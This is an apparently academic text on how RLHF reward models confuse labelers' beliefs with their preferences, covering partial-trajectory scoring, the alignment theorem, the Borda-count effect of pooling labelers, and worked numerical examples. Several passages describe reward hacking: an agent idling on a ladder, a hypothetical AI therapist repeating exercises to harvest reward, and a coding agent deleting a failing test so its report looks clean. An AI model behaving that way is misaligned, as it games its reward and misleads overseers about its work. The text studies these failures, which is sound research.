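Stating the odds removes the uncertainty about beliefs, but the chooser's attitude to risk may still be hard to recover. Buchanan and Foster told their language models the average return and spread of every investment on offer. They warn that under a common formula for risk aversion, the utility gap between two investments shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows. Under a logit model, an extremely cautious chooser would then pick almost at random, so the same choice frequency can fit both moderate and extreme caution. They avoided this by using a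 utility function in which the gap changes steadily with risk aversion.

### How well the premises hold

When a labeler compares two limericks for humour, her beliefs about hidden facts play little part because she can see everything that matters to her. Uncertainty matters more when she compares factual answers, advice or code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labelers as remedies.

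*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides direct evidence that beliefs affect choices. In its human study, priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities caused a statistically significant change in their stated preferences. The study does not show that people multiply probabilities by worths, as the argument assumes. If they follow a rougher rule, the developer has to work out that rule too, which makes the ambiguity worse.

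*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that labelers may not have stable preferences about these outputs at all. It reports experiments on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a data set of judgments about harm. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points. If labelers have no stable preferences, even a better method could not separate their preferences from their beliefs. But some of the inconsistency could come from labelers with stable preferences who keep changing their minds about the facts.

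The premise that the data contain only choices is the easiest to change, because developers decide what to collect.

### What restores identification

A developer could tell labelers how likely each summary is to be correct. With stated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the reward gap is 1 for Nina, 3 for Omar and 1 for Ruth. With 0.6 and 0.5, the gaps become 0.33, 1 and 0.8. The change in the gap shows how much each labeler values correctness. Any gap that remains when the probabilities are equal reflects a taste for style.

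Helzner proved more generally that choices between lotteries with known probabilities identify the utilities of the possible outcomes if the lotteries are varied enough, which takes at least as many lotteries as there are outcomes. In his simulations, however, replacing ordinary choices with the same number of lottery choices narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1 percent. The method also requires someone to know the probabilities and labelers to believe them.

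Beliefs can also be inferred from choices when the worths of the outcomes are known. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a comparison of humans and ChatGPT, fixes the missing unit by treating the reward for a correct decision as known, then infers the subjects' beliefs from their choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves a related result, in which choices between options with certain outcomes first determine the utilities, and choices that involve uncertain options then reveal the distribution of the person's beliefs.

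In the summary example, Nina would first compare a summary she knows is correct with one she knows is wrong, which gives a gap of 3.33. She would then compare the unchecked confident summary with the wrong one, which gives a gap of 2.67. Dividing 2.67 by 3.33 gives her belief, 0.8. All these summaries need the same style, or Ruth's taste for confidence would distort the result.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) finds a similar dependence in an economic model of how people gather information before choosing. An analyst who doesn't know people's prior beliefs can recover only some features of one of the utilities. Once the analyst has all the utilities, they can also recover the prior beliefs from people's choices, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

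The most direct way to separate beliefs from preferences is to ask labelers how likely they think each answer is to be correct. If Nina reports 0.8 and 0.5, and style doesn't matter to her, dividing her reward gap by 0.3 gives how much she values correctness. The result is sensitive to errors in her report. If she said 0.7 instead of 0.8, the result would be 5 instead of 3.33. Labelers may also adjust their reported beliefs to justify the choice they just made. Baccelli adds that relying on verbal reports means giving up on inferring beliefs from choices alone, which was the point of Savage's approach.

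*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) supplements ordinary preferences with preferences between lotteries whose outcomes each combine a state of the world with a prize. In the example of the crashing program, a labeler might compare having a broken login and a fix for it with having a broken reporting tool and a fix for that. If her answers agree with her ordinary preferences within each state, her beliefs become unique again, even though utility depends on the state. But no one can give her a choice of which code is broken, so the developer has to trust her answers to a hypothetical question.

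Developers could also try to model labelers' beliefs instead of asking about them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores this idea in theory, but notes that such a model cannot be precise in practice because nobody has a full list of the features people pay attention to.

**Varied evidence.** A developer can show labelers new evidence while the possible outcomes stay the same. In the example of the crashing program, A and B were originally worth 1.5 and 0.5 more than the apology. The labeler now sees an extract from the error log, which makes a login bug seem more likely, and her gaps change to 1.8 and 0.2. Let u_L and u_R be the worth of a successful login fix and a successful reporting fix. Each gap is a belief times a worth, and the two beliefs must add up to 1 both before and after, so

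1.5/u_L + 0.5/u_R = 1 and 1.8/u_L + 0.2/u_R = 1.

The only solution is that both fixes are worth 2 and her belief in a login bug rose from 0.75 to 0.9. Values of 3 and 1, which explained the original choices equally well, would now require beliefs of 0.6 and 0.2, which do not add to 1. The developer did not need to know in advance how persuasive the extract would be.

This is close to the algebra behind a theorem of Baccelli's. He considers people whose probabilities differ from one act to another, for instance because they can influence which state occurs. If those probabilities vary enough, and the utilities do not also vary with the act, choices determine both beliefs and utilities. He shows that the probabilities can also vary enough without influence, if people judge each act by the least favourable of several probability estimates. But if someone applies the same probabilities to every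 act, as in ordinary expected utility, choices at a single moment cannot identify their beliefs.

Changing the evidence gets around this limit by showing what the same person chooses under different beliefs, but the evidence must change her beliefs without changing what she values. An error log might not meet this condition if she also likes answers that come with technical detail. The calculation above also assumed that a useless fix is worth exactly as much as an apology, and dropping that assumption adds unknowns. A longer list of possible causes requires more pieces of evidence, so each comparison needs labels under several conditions.

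If labelers are known to judge the facts correctly, a developer can measure how often each kind of answer is correct and use that frequency in place of the labelers' beliefs. This requires reliable answers to check against, and it works only on tasks that people already judge well. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object to a similar assumption about judgments of unfinished behaviour, because people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they cannot make well themselves.

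### Whether prediction is enough

The difference between beliefs and preferences does not matter if a developer only wants to predict which answer labelers will choose. Nina, Omar and Ruth make the same choices with the same probabilities, so one reward model predicts all three perfectly. Such a model is also reasonable for choosing among a few answers from the model that produced the training data, provided the labelers were roughly right about which signs go with correct answers.

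The reply fails when training changes the relation between how an answer looks and whether it is true. Suppose the starting model tended to sound confident when it was right, so the labelers had good reason to trust confident summaries. The reward model learns to score a confident summary 1 point above a hedged one. Training then pushes the policy to sound confident everywhere, including where the starting model would have hedged for good reason. Suppose that on those prompts, a confident summary's probability of being correct is 0.1 lower than a hedged one's. The reward model still scores the confident summary 1 point higher, but by the labelers' own values it is worth 0.33 less to Nina, 1 less to Omar and 0.6 more to Ruth.

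*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting new comparisons when a policy starts to produce unfamiliar answers. In this example, that helps only if the labelers notice that confidence has become a bad sign. Otherwise, they will keep choosing the confident summary 73.1 percent of the time, and the reward model will predict the new labels as well as it predicted the old ones. A developer who knew Nina's values could combine them with a fact-check and score the confident summary 0.33 lower, but the developer can't learn those values from the comparisons alone.

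## Judging behaviour that is not yet finished

Besides beliefs about hidden facts, labelers have beliefs about the future, which matter most when a developer asks them to compare partial trajectories, such as two short videos of a robot that has not yet reached its goal. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of chess. A labeler who cares only about winning may often pick the unfinished game in which the player has captured the opponent's queen, because she expects that player to win. The developer could easily learn from her choices that capturing queens is good, when the correct lesson is that winning is good.

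### Three scores for a partial trajectory

To apply the Bradley–Terry formula, the developer has to assume how a labeler scores each trajectory. Suppose a partial trajectory starts in state s₀, runs for T steps and ends in state s_T. Researchers have proposed three scores. Each sum in them runs over the T steps without discounting.

| Score | Formula | What the labeler judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | What has happened so far |
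| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] | How good each decision was |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | What has happened, plus what she expects to follow |

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V\*(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from s onwards. Each term of the cumulative advantage is therefore zero for a best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues proposed this score and work with its negative, which they call regret. V without a star is the labeler's estimate of the end state's value, which may be wrong.

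When transitions are deterministic, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the cumulative advantage becomes Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀). This is the bootstrapped return with V = V\*, minus the value of the starting state. The two scores therefore predict the same choices between trajectories that start in the same state. Their predictions can differ when transitions are random. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has high partial and bootstrapped returns, but its cumulative advantage is negative because buying the ticket was a bad decision regardless of the outcome.

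Labelers are usually assumed to judge by partial return, which can give odd results. Knox and colleagues describe two videos of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not yet hit anything. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so a labeler who judged by partial return would prefer the first video.

Marklund and Van Roy compare the scores on a grid where a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. Trajectory A moves left, away from the treasure, and has a partial return of −1. Trajectory B moves towards the treasure and has a partial return of −2 because it is twice as long. Most people would prefer B, but someone who thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right would prefer A.

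Suppose the grid is a row of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. Each step has a reward of −1, the treasure in cell 7 has a reward of 10, and the robot starts in cell 1. A takes it to cell 0 and B takes it to cell 3. The table shows the scores of two labelers with the same goal and α = 1, each using her own beliefs about the grid.

| | Thinks cell 0 is a dead end | Thinks the grid wraps around |
|---|---|---|
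| Value of cell 0, where A ends | 3 | 9 |
| Value of cell 3, where B ends | 6 | 6 |
| Bootstrapped returns of A and B | 2 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
| Cumulative advantages of A and B | −2 and 0 | 0 and −4 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.119 | 0.982 |

Under partial return, both labelers would choose A with probability 0.731, since beliefs about the grid play no part in that score.

### What regret can identify

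Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable in their sense, meaning that unlimited data determine the optimal policies. The proof relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which a trajectory reaches exactly when every action in it is optimal. With unlimited comparisons of all trajectories of a given length, the developer can rank them by regret, and the trajectories with the least regret contain all the optimal actions and no others. The result holds with or without noise, as long as the labeler picks the trajectory with lower regret more than half the time and picks each equally often when their regrets are equal. The developer does not need to know the labeler's discount factor.

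Partial return has no such minimum, and Knox and colleagues found three situations in which even unlimited data fail to identify the optimal policies. One arises because the comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to every step's reward, and this constant can reverse the purpose of a task that the agent can finish early. Another arises when labelers compare single steps. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, so the choices contain no information about how much later rewards should count.

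The remaining situation is a labeler whose choices contain no noise. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins some amount or loses 10 with even odds. The risk is worth taking if a win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a labeler who judges outcomes by partial return prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, so her choices are identical. If her choices were noisy in the way Bradley–Terry assumes, with α = 1, their frequencies would differ between the two cases, but only slightly. She would choose the safe outcome over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11.

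The same problem can arise without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a maze directly, with a penalty of 10, or take a detour of two steps with equal penalties. A labeler who compares single steps without noise prefers either step of the detour to the direct exit, whether the penalty per step is 4 or 6. But the detour is better in the first case, with a total penalty of 8, and worse in the second, with a total of 12.

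In the gamble, a labeler who judged by regret would reveal the right policy, but her choices might look strange. If a win is worth 11, she would prefer the risky action to the safe one even after watching it lose. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks.

### Do people look ahead?

To find out how people judge partial trajectories, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of partial trajectories. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

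On preferences the models had not been fitted to, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing at even odds. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the recorded choice. Regret therefore predicted better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual choices well. In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return fixed, people still favoured the van whose position had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

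The regret model also needed fewer labels to learn a good policy. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 human preferences, it produced near-optimal policies more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always succeeded. This test favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced policies that did worse than random movement.

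The experiment is good evidence that people look ahead. It is less informative about what happens when they are wrong about the future, because the researchers had taught the workers the rules and rewards and let them practise.

Developers can also try to change how people judge. *Models of human preference* treats the choice model as something to discover, whereas *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training people to follow one. Participants saw the van's score so far, learned to compare trajectories by that score, and were explicitly told not to pick a path because it looked likely to do better later. If such training works, partial return becomes a more accurate assumption, but labelers have to ignore what they know about the future.

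The regret model is demanding in a different way because it assumes that labelers understand the environment well enough to estimate the value of each action, as *SP3O* (2026) points out. *SP3O* proposes a model between partial return and regret, and suggests that labelers can learn some of what they need to know by watching the trajectories.

On the treasure grid, a false belief is enough to mislead a developer who assumes regret. The labeler who thinks the grid wraps around regards a step left from cell 0 as the best possible decision, but the step only pushes the robot against the wall. A learning program that uses the true layout has to find a reward that makes this step optimal, so it will assign a large reward to pushing against the wall, which the labeler never wanted.

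### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

With bootstrapped return, the developer can learn the right reward from the same labeler, because the model treats her expectations as a separate unknown. The developer fits a reward function r and a value function V to her choices, then discards V.

This works because each labeler expects the same future from any two trajectories that end in the same state. Compare trajectory A, in which the robot steps from cell 1 to cell 0, with a trajectory of no steps, in which the robot is already in cell 0. The labeler who believes in wrapping scores them 8 and 9, and the other labeler scores them 2 and 3. Both have a gap of −1, which is the true reward for the step, so both pick A with probability 0.269. Their beliefs do affect other comparisons, such as the one between a robot in cell 0 and a robot in cell 3, where the first labeler scores cell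 0 higher by 3 and the second scores cell 3 higher by 3.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result, which they call the alignment theorem. It connects a person's choices between partial trajectories to her preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories that continue forever. They make two assumptions:

- Some reward function represents her preferences between these lotteries. She prefers the one with the higher long-run average reward and, when the averages are equal, the one that gains more along the way.
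- She has some picture of how the agent will act and how the environment will respond. She prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when she would prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues according to this picture.

The theorem then guarantees that some pair of functions r and V explains all her choices between partial trajectories. In every such pair, r correctly represents her preferences between lotteries. She can be wrong about how both the environment and the agent will behave. The main restriction is that she must expect the current state to have no effect on how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

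The theorem can also cover a labeler who ignores the future and judges by partial return. She behaves as if every trajectory led to an imaginary state where nothing more happens, so V is zero everywhere. Adding this state to the model makes her choices satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

If choices are noisy, preferences can be identified as long as the labeler picks the trajectory she prefers more than half the time and the data include every pair of partial trajectories, each compared an unlimited number of times. Long trajectories are important here because they can contain rewards in different proportions, much as a lottery would. If the choices follow the logistic curve, their frequencies provide more information, and short trajectories can be enough.

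The model assumes that the labeler's V depends only on the state in which a trajectory ends. But people may also learn about the agent from how it got there. Suppose one robot goes straight to cell 3 and another wanders back and forth first. If a labeler expects the second robot to keep wandering, she gives the same end state two different values, and her expectations no longer cancel when she compares the two trajectories. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a related extension, in which the labeler is unsure how the environment works and updates her beliefs as she watches.

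Their result also assumes that the labeler sees what has already happened. It does not cover cases where she misperceives past events, such as when a coding agent deletes a failing test and she sees only a message that all tests pass. Her false belief is then about the trajectory itself, so the model treats it as part of the reward.

### A simulation with two believers

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated labelers. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls, while the other thought it could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side. The second labeler therefore gave high values to the other corners as well.

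The labelers compared random trajectories of length 3, choosing according to the logistic curve and their bootstrapped returns. To make the task harder, the researchers removed all pairs that ended in the same cell. They then fitted a reward and a value for every cell and rescaled the learned rewards from 0 to 1. Both data sets led to the same reward function, and each needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a root mean squared error of 0.1.

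That is a lot of data for a problem with only 25 rewards and 25 values to estimate, at about 300 comparisons per unknown. The remaining error was still not negligible, since estimating a reward of zero in every cell would have given an error of 0.2. The simulated labelers also followed the assumed model exactly, which people would not.

When the researchers multiplied one labeler's values by 2, 4 or 8, learning became much slower because expectations increasingly outweighed the rewards. Comparing only trajectories with the same end state removed the influence of expectations and sped up learning, especially when the values were large. A developer can therefore reduce the effect of beliefs without measuring them, as long as there are different routes to the same state.

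### What happens if the model is wrong

A developer rarely knows which score labelers use, so it helps to know which assumptions about it are safe even if wrong. The table gives Marklund and Van Roy's results for unlimited data. For choices by cumulative advantage, they also assume that the learning program has an accurate model of the environment. "Yes" means the learned reward agrees with the labeler's goals, and "no" means it may not.

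| Labeler chooses by | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table. It includes partial return as the special case where V is zero. It fails only when a labeler with false beliefs judges decisions rather than outcomes, in which case the other two assumptions also fail.

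The answer is "yes" for a labeler who judges by cumulative advantage while the program assumes partial return, even though the program then treats advantages as rewards. Knox and colleagues explain why this does no harm if the advantages are exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can therefore earn at most 0 in total, which it does by always taking a best action. The researchers suggest this is why assuming partial return often works well in practice, although it describes people poorly. Small errors in the learned advantages can still make the agent seek or avoid the end of a task.

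If labelers use bootstrapped return and the program assumes partial return, the learned rewards depend on which pairs the labelers compare. Suppose action a earns 0 and action a′ earns 0.5 from the same state. In one pair, a leads to a state worth 1, while a′ leads to a state worth −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of the next state gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the labeler picks the trajectory with a 82 percent of the time. If the data contain enough pairs like this, the program will assign a higher reward to a than to a′, even if the labeler's expectations are correct.

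### Mistaking value for reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out how harmful this can be. Their program learns a reward for each state from comparisons between pairs of one-step trajectories that start in the same state. Both trajectories share that state's reward, so the labeler's choice depends only on the believed values of the two end states. Because the program assumes partial return, it treats these values as rewards. If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant.

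Potential shaping safely guides an agent towards the goal by rewarding promising states, because the agent gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. But if the reward of a state equals its value, the agent receives that reward again for every step it stays there.

In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 per step and where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a reward of M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The table uses ε = 0.1 and M = 20 and sets the learned reward of the common state to zero.

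| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental state | −1 | 15.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.4 |

An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 1.58 per step. Under the learned reward, this policy earns 2.85 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 15.8. The trained agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.1, the threshold is 1.12, so the agent makes this mistake in almost every case where reaching the goal is worthwhile.

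The agent can get stuck even when the learned reward is only partly value. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, the agent in the example gets stuck once value has a weight of about 17 percent, or about 6 percent with ε = 0.01. Marklund and colleagues expect longer trajectories, which contain more actual reward, to produce a mixture of this general kind, though not necessarily an exact weighted average.

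The example requires an environment where the agent can visit the rewarding state only rarely but can remain in a promising, unrewarding state indefinitely. Both conditions held in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

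If the program attaches rewards to actions instead of states, the same single-step comparisons determine the differences between the advantages of the actions available in each state. The learned rewards therefore equal the advantages up to a constant for each state, which the comparisons do not determine. With the right constants, the rewards are exactly the advantages and lead to the right policy.

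### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A labeler's expectations also depend on how competent she thinks the agent is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a poor one. A labeler who overestimates a car that drives poorly may prefer the cliff road, and training on her choice could cause the car to drive off the cliff.

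The model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the labeler imagines the agent will follow. If the agent can learn any policy and receives unlimited noiseless choices, the labeler should imagine perfect behaviour. Otherwise, she should imagine something closer to the best policy that training could produce from the available pairs.

Dandekar and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If the labeler misjudges the expected return of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most

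δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. An error of 1 can therefore cost up to 10 when γ = 0.9, and up to 100 when γ = 0.99. The proof covers comparisons of single steps with no noise, and it assumes that the final policy has a separate entry for each state and respects every preference. It says little about large neural networks, which can spread an error from one state to many others.

The researchers also simulated an agent that moved at random some of the time, on a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 200 at the goal and −200 at each of two cliff cells. The simulated labelers had different beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. The table shows the average return after training, with matched beliefs in bold.

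| Noise the labeler assumed | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Matched beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. When the true noise was 0.1, assuming perfect control gave a higher return than matched beliefs (3.11 against 1.47), a difference well outside the margins of error. Performance did not decline steadily as the mismatch grew. With true noise of 0.5, for example, assuming 0.1 was worse than assuming 0. The simulation shows that beliefs about ability can matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish that accurate beliefs are always best.

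### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people by asking 259 participants to judge videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time with a manoeuvre that required skill, such as overtaking, while the other drove more cautiously.

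After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed a few to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they analysed the average of the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the unsafe driving preferred caution more than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015, after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect was small: a randomly chosen person who had seen the unsafe driving would be more cautious than one who had seen the safe driving about 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The group without an introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

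These results support the claim that beliefs about an agent affect preferences, but with two reservations. The videos may have changed how confident people felt, and so which answers entered the analysis. Watching a crash might also make someone care more about safety, whatever she thinks of the car's ability, so the study may have changed preferences as well as beliefs.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about an agent's limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds, but Marklund and Van Roy's theorem holds even if the labeler's expectations are wrong. The difference arises because Dandekar and colleagues trained their simulated agent directly on the preferences, so a mistaken expectation could enter the policy. By contrast, a program that fits bootstrapped return can remove the expectation and plan with the reward alone, if it has enough suitable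 comparisons and a good model of the environment.

### Conversations and tool use

None of this matters much when a labeler compares two complete answers to a single prompt and the task ends there. Both trajectories start in the same state, and the labeler has no later events to predict. As Knox and colleagues note, regret and partial return then give the same choice probabilities, provided each action has only one possible result. Bootstrapped return does too, if the value of a finished task is zero. The labeler's beliefs about whether an answer is correct still affect the comparison.

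In a longer conversation, each reply is a step in an unfinished trajectory. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and a correct answer is worth 10. The assistant can answer immediately, with a 0.6 chance of being right, or ask a clarifying question, which subtracts 1 for the user's effort. The labeler thinks an answer after clarification has a 0.9 chance of being right. Answering now is worth 6 to her and asking first is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so she prefers the clarifying question, with probability 0.881 if α = 1. Once the user has replied, answering is worth 9 and asking another question only 8, so she prefers the answer.

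If the reward model gives each reply the worth just calculated, an assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn will ask once and then answer, as it should. But a developer who trains the assistant to maximise the sum of these scores over the conversation will reward unnecessary questions, because each question's score already includes the worth of the expected answer. Asking once and then answering scores 8 + 9 = 17. Asking five questions before answering scores 5 × 8 + 9 = 49, although its true worth is only −5 + 9 = 4.

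Comparisons leave a constant undetermined at each prompt, and that constant affects the total score of a conversation. If the developer shifts the scores so that the best reply at every turn gets 0, the first question and the final answer both score 0 and each unnecessary question scores −1, so asking once gives the highest total.

Knox and colleagues observe that developers often train conversational models as if each reply were a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This is reasonable if labelers already take the future into account, because their preferences then indicate which reply is best for the conversation as a whole. It is less reasonable if labelers judge only the immediate reply, or if they are wrong about how the user will respond.

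Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin treatment by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. A reward model trained on therapists' preferences between transcripts might reward these short exercises because they usually lead to recovery. Since a recovered patient stops coming, the AI therapist could collect more reward by repeating the short exercises forever.

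The same problem arises when labelers judge a tool-using agent partway through a job. One coding agent may have begun a thorough repair that leaves the program temporarily broken, while another has added a quick patch that makes it run. A labeler's preference between them depends partly on whether she thinks the first agent can finish the repair. Showing her the completed work removes that uncertainty, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that comparing full trajectories makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

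Comparing different routes to the same end state is also less practical for language models than for robots. Two coding agents may produce identical files, which lets the labeler compare how much time or money each spent. But the state of a conversation normally includes everything said so far, so two conversations with different replies never reach the same state. To separate the value of a reply from the labeler's expectations for the rest of the conversation, a developer has to assume that some different conversations have the same future value.

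## Pooling labelers who differ, and what rankings add

Developers normally pool many people's choices and fit one reward to the pooled data, ignoring who made each choice. If those people want different things, the fitted reward may not match any one person's preferences.

Suppose 65 percent of labelers prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of reward, while the other 35 percent prefer B by 6. Everyone has α = 1. The larger group picks A with probability 0.881 and the smaller group with probability 0.002, so A's overall win rate is

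0.65 × 0.881 + 0.35 × 0.002 = 0.573.

Bradley–Terry turns this into a reward gap of 0.30 in A's favour. But the mean of the labelers' own gaps is 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 6 = −0.8, which favours B. With λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on the fitted reward gives A 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a policy trained on the mean reward.

The two results differ because the logistic curve flattens. Once someone almost always picks B, preferring it more strongly hardly changes her choices. If the smaller group preferred B by 60 instead of 6, A's win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

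If everyone mildly preferred A, by 0.30, the win rate would be the same, but the mean would favour A. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that such pairs of populations exist for every nonlinear link function. With a linear link, the average choice probability would depend only on the average gap.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as a labeler's identity or the instructions she received. They proved that if labelers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others.

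The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the observed one. Otherwise, a small change to that answer's reward would reduce the loss. An answer's predicted average win rate rises with its reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on chess tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count.

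In the following example, two groups compare three answers and choose without noise.

| Answer | Reward to 55% of labelers | Reward to 45% of labelers | Mean reward | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 55% | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 22.5% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, and A has the highest mean reward, yet the fitted reward ranks B first. B does well because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the comparisons, A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist, so the Borda count and mean reward can differ for reasons other than majorities overruling minorities. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and mention the usual criticism that this rewards bland answers.

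Labelers can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 45 percent while A's stays at 55 percent, so A wins. A developer can change the result without anyone lying by keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair, as many projects that collect several labels per pair do. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which selects A in the example.

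Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted order matches the order of mean rewards if each person's deviations from the mean are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every answer. Scattered differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. The example violates them, because the two groups differ by 10 in their opinions of A and by only 1 in their opinions of B.

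All of this assumes that each answer can have its own score. A real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so it can fail to respect even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank answer A below answer B even though every labeler prefers A. This happens because misranking that pair lets the model match other comparisons better.

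### Whether rewards can be added across people

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues can make the mean reward seem correct and the Borda count seem like an error. A company trains a chatbot on college admissions with feedback from its customers. Most of these customers are rich and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The change is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it leaves some poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

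But a mean adds one person's 2 to another person's 6, which makes sense only if both use the same unit, and comparisons can't establish a common unit. A labeler's choices determine only the product of α and her reward gap. Suppose the 35 percent who seemed to prefer B by 6 actually prefer it by 2 and have an α of 3. Their choices would be the same, but the mean would now favour A by 0.6. Even unlimited data with every label linked to its labeler would not show which description is right. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

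A developer can impose a common unit, for example by setting each person's best answer to 1 and worst to 0. This scaling is only a convention for one labeler, but across labelers it assumes that the choice matters equally to everyone. When there are only two options and the comparisons are noiseless, pooling the scaled scores amounts to a majority vote. The assumption is plainly wrong in the Pell Grant case, but we know this from facts about income and tuition fees, which the comparisons do not contain.

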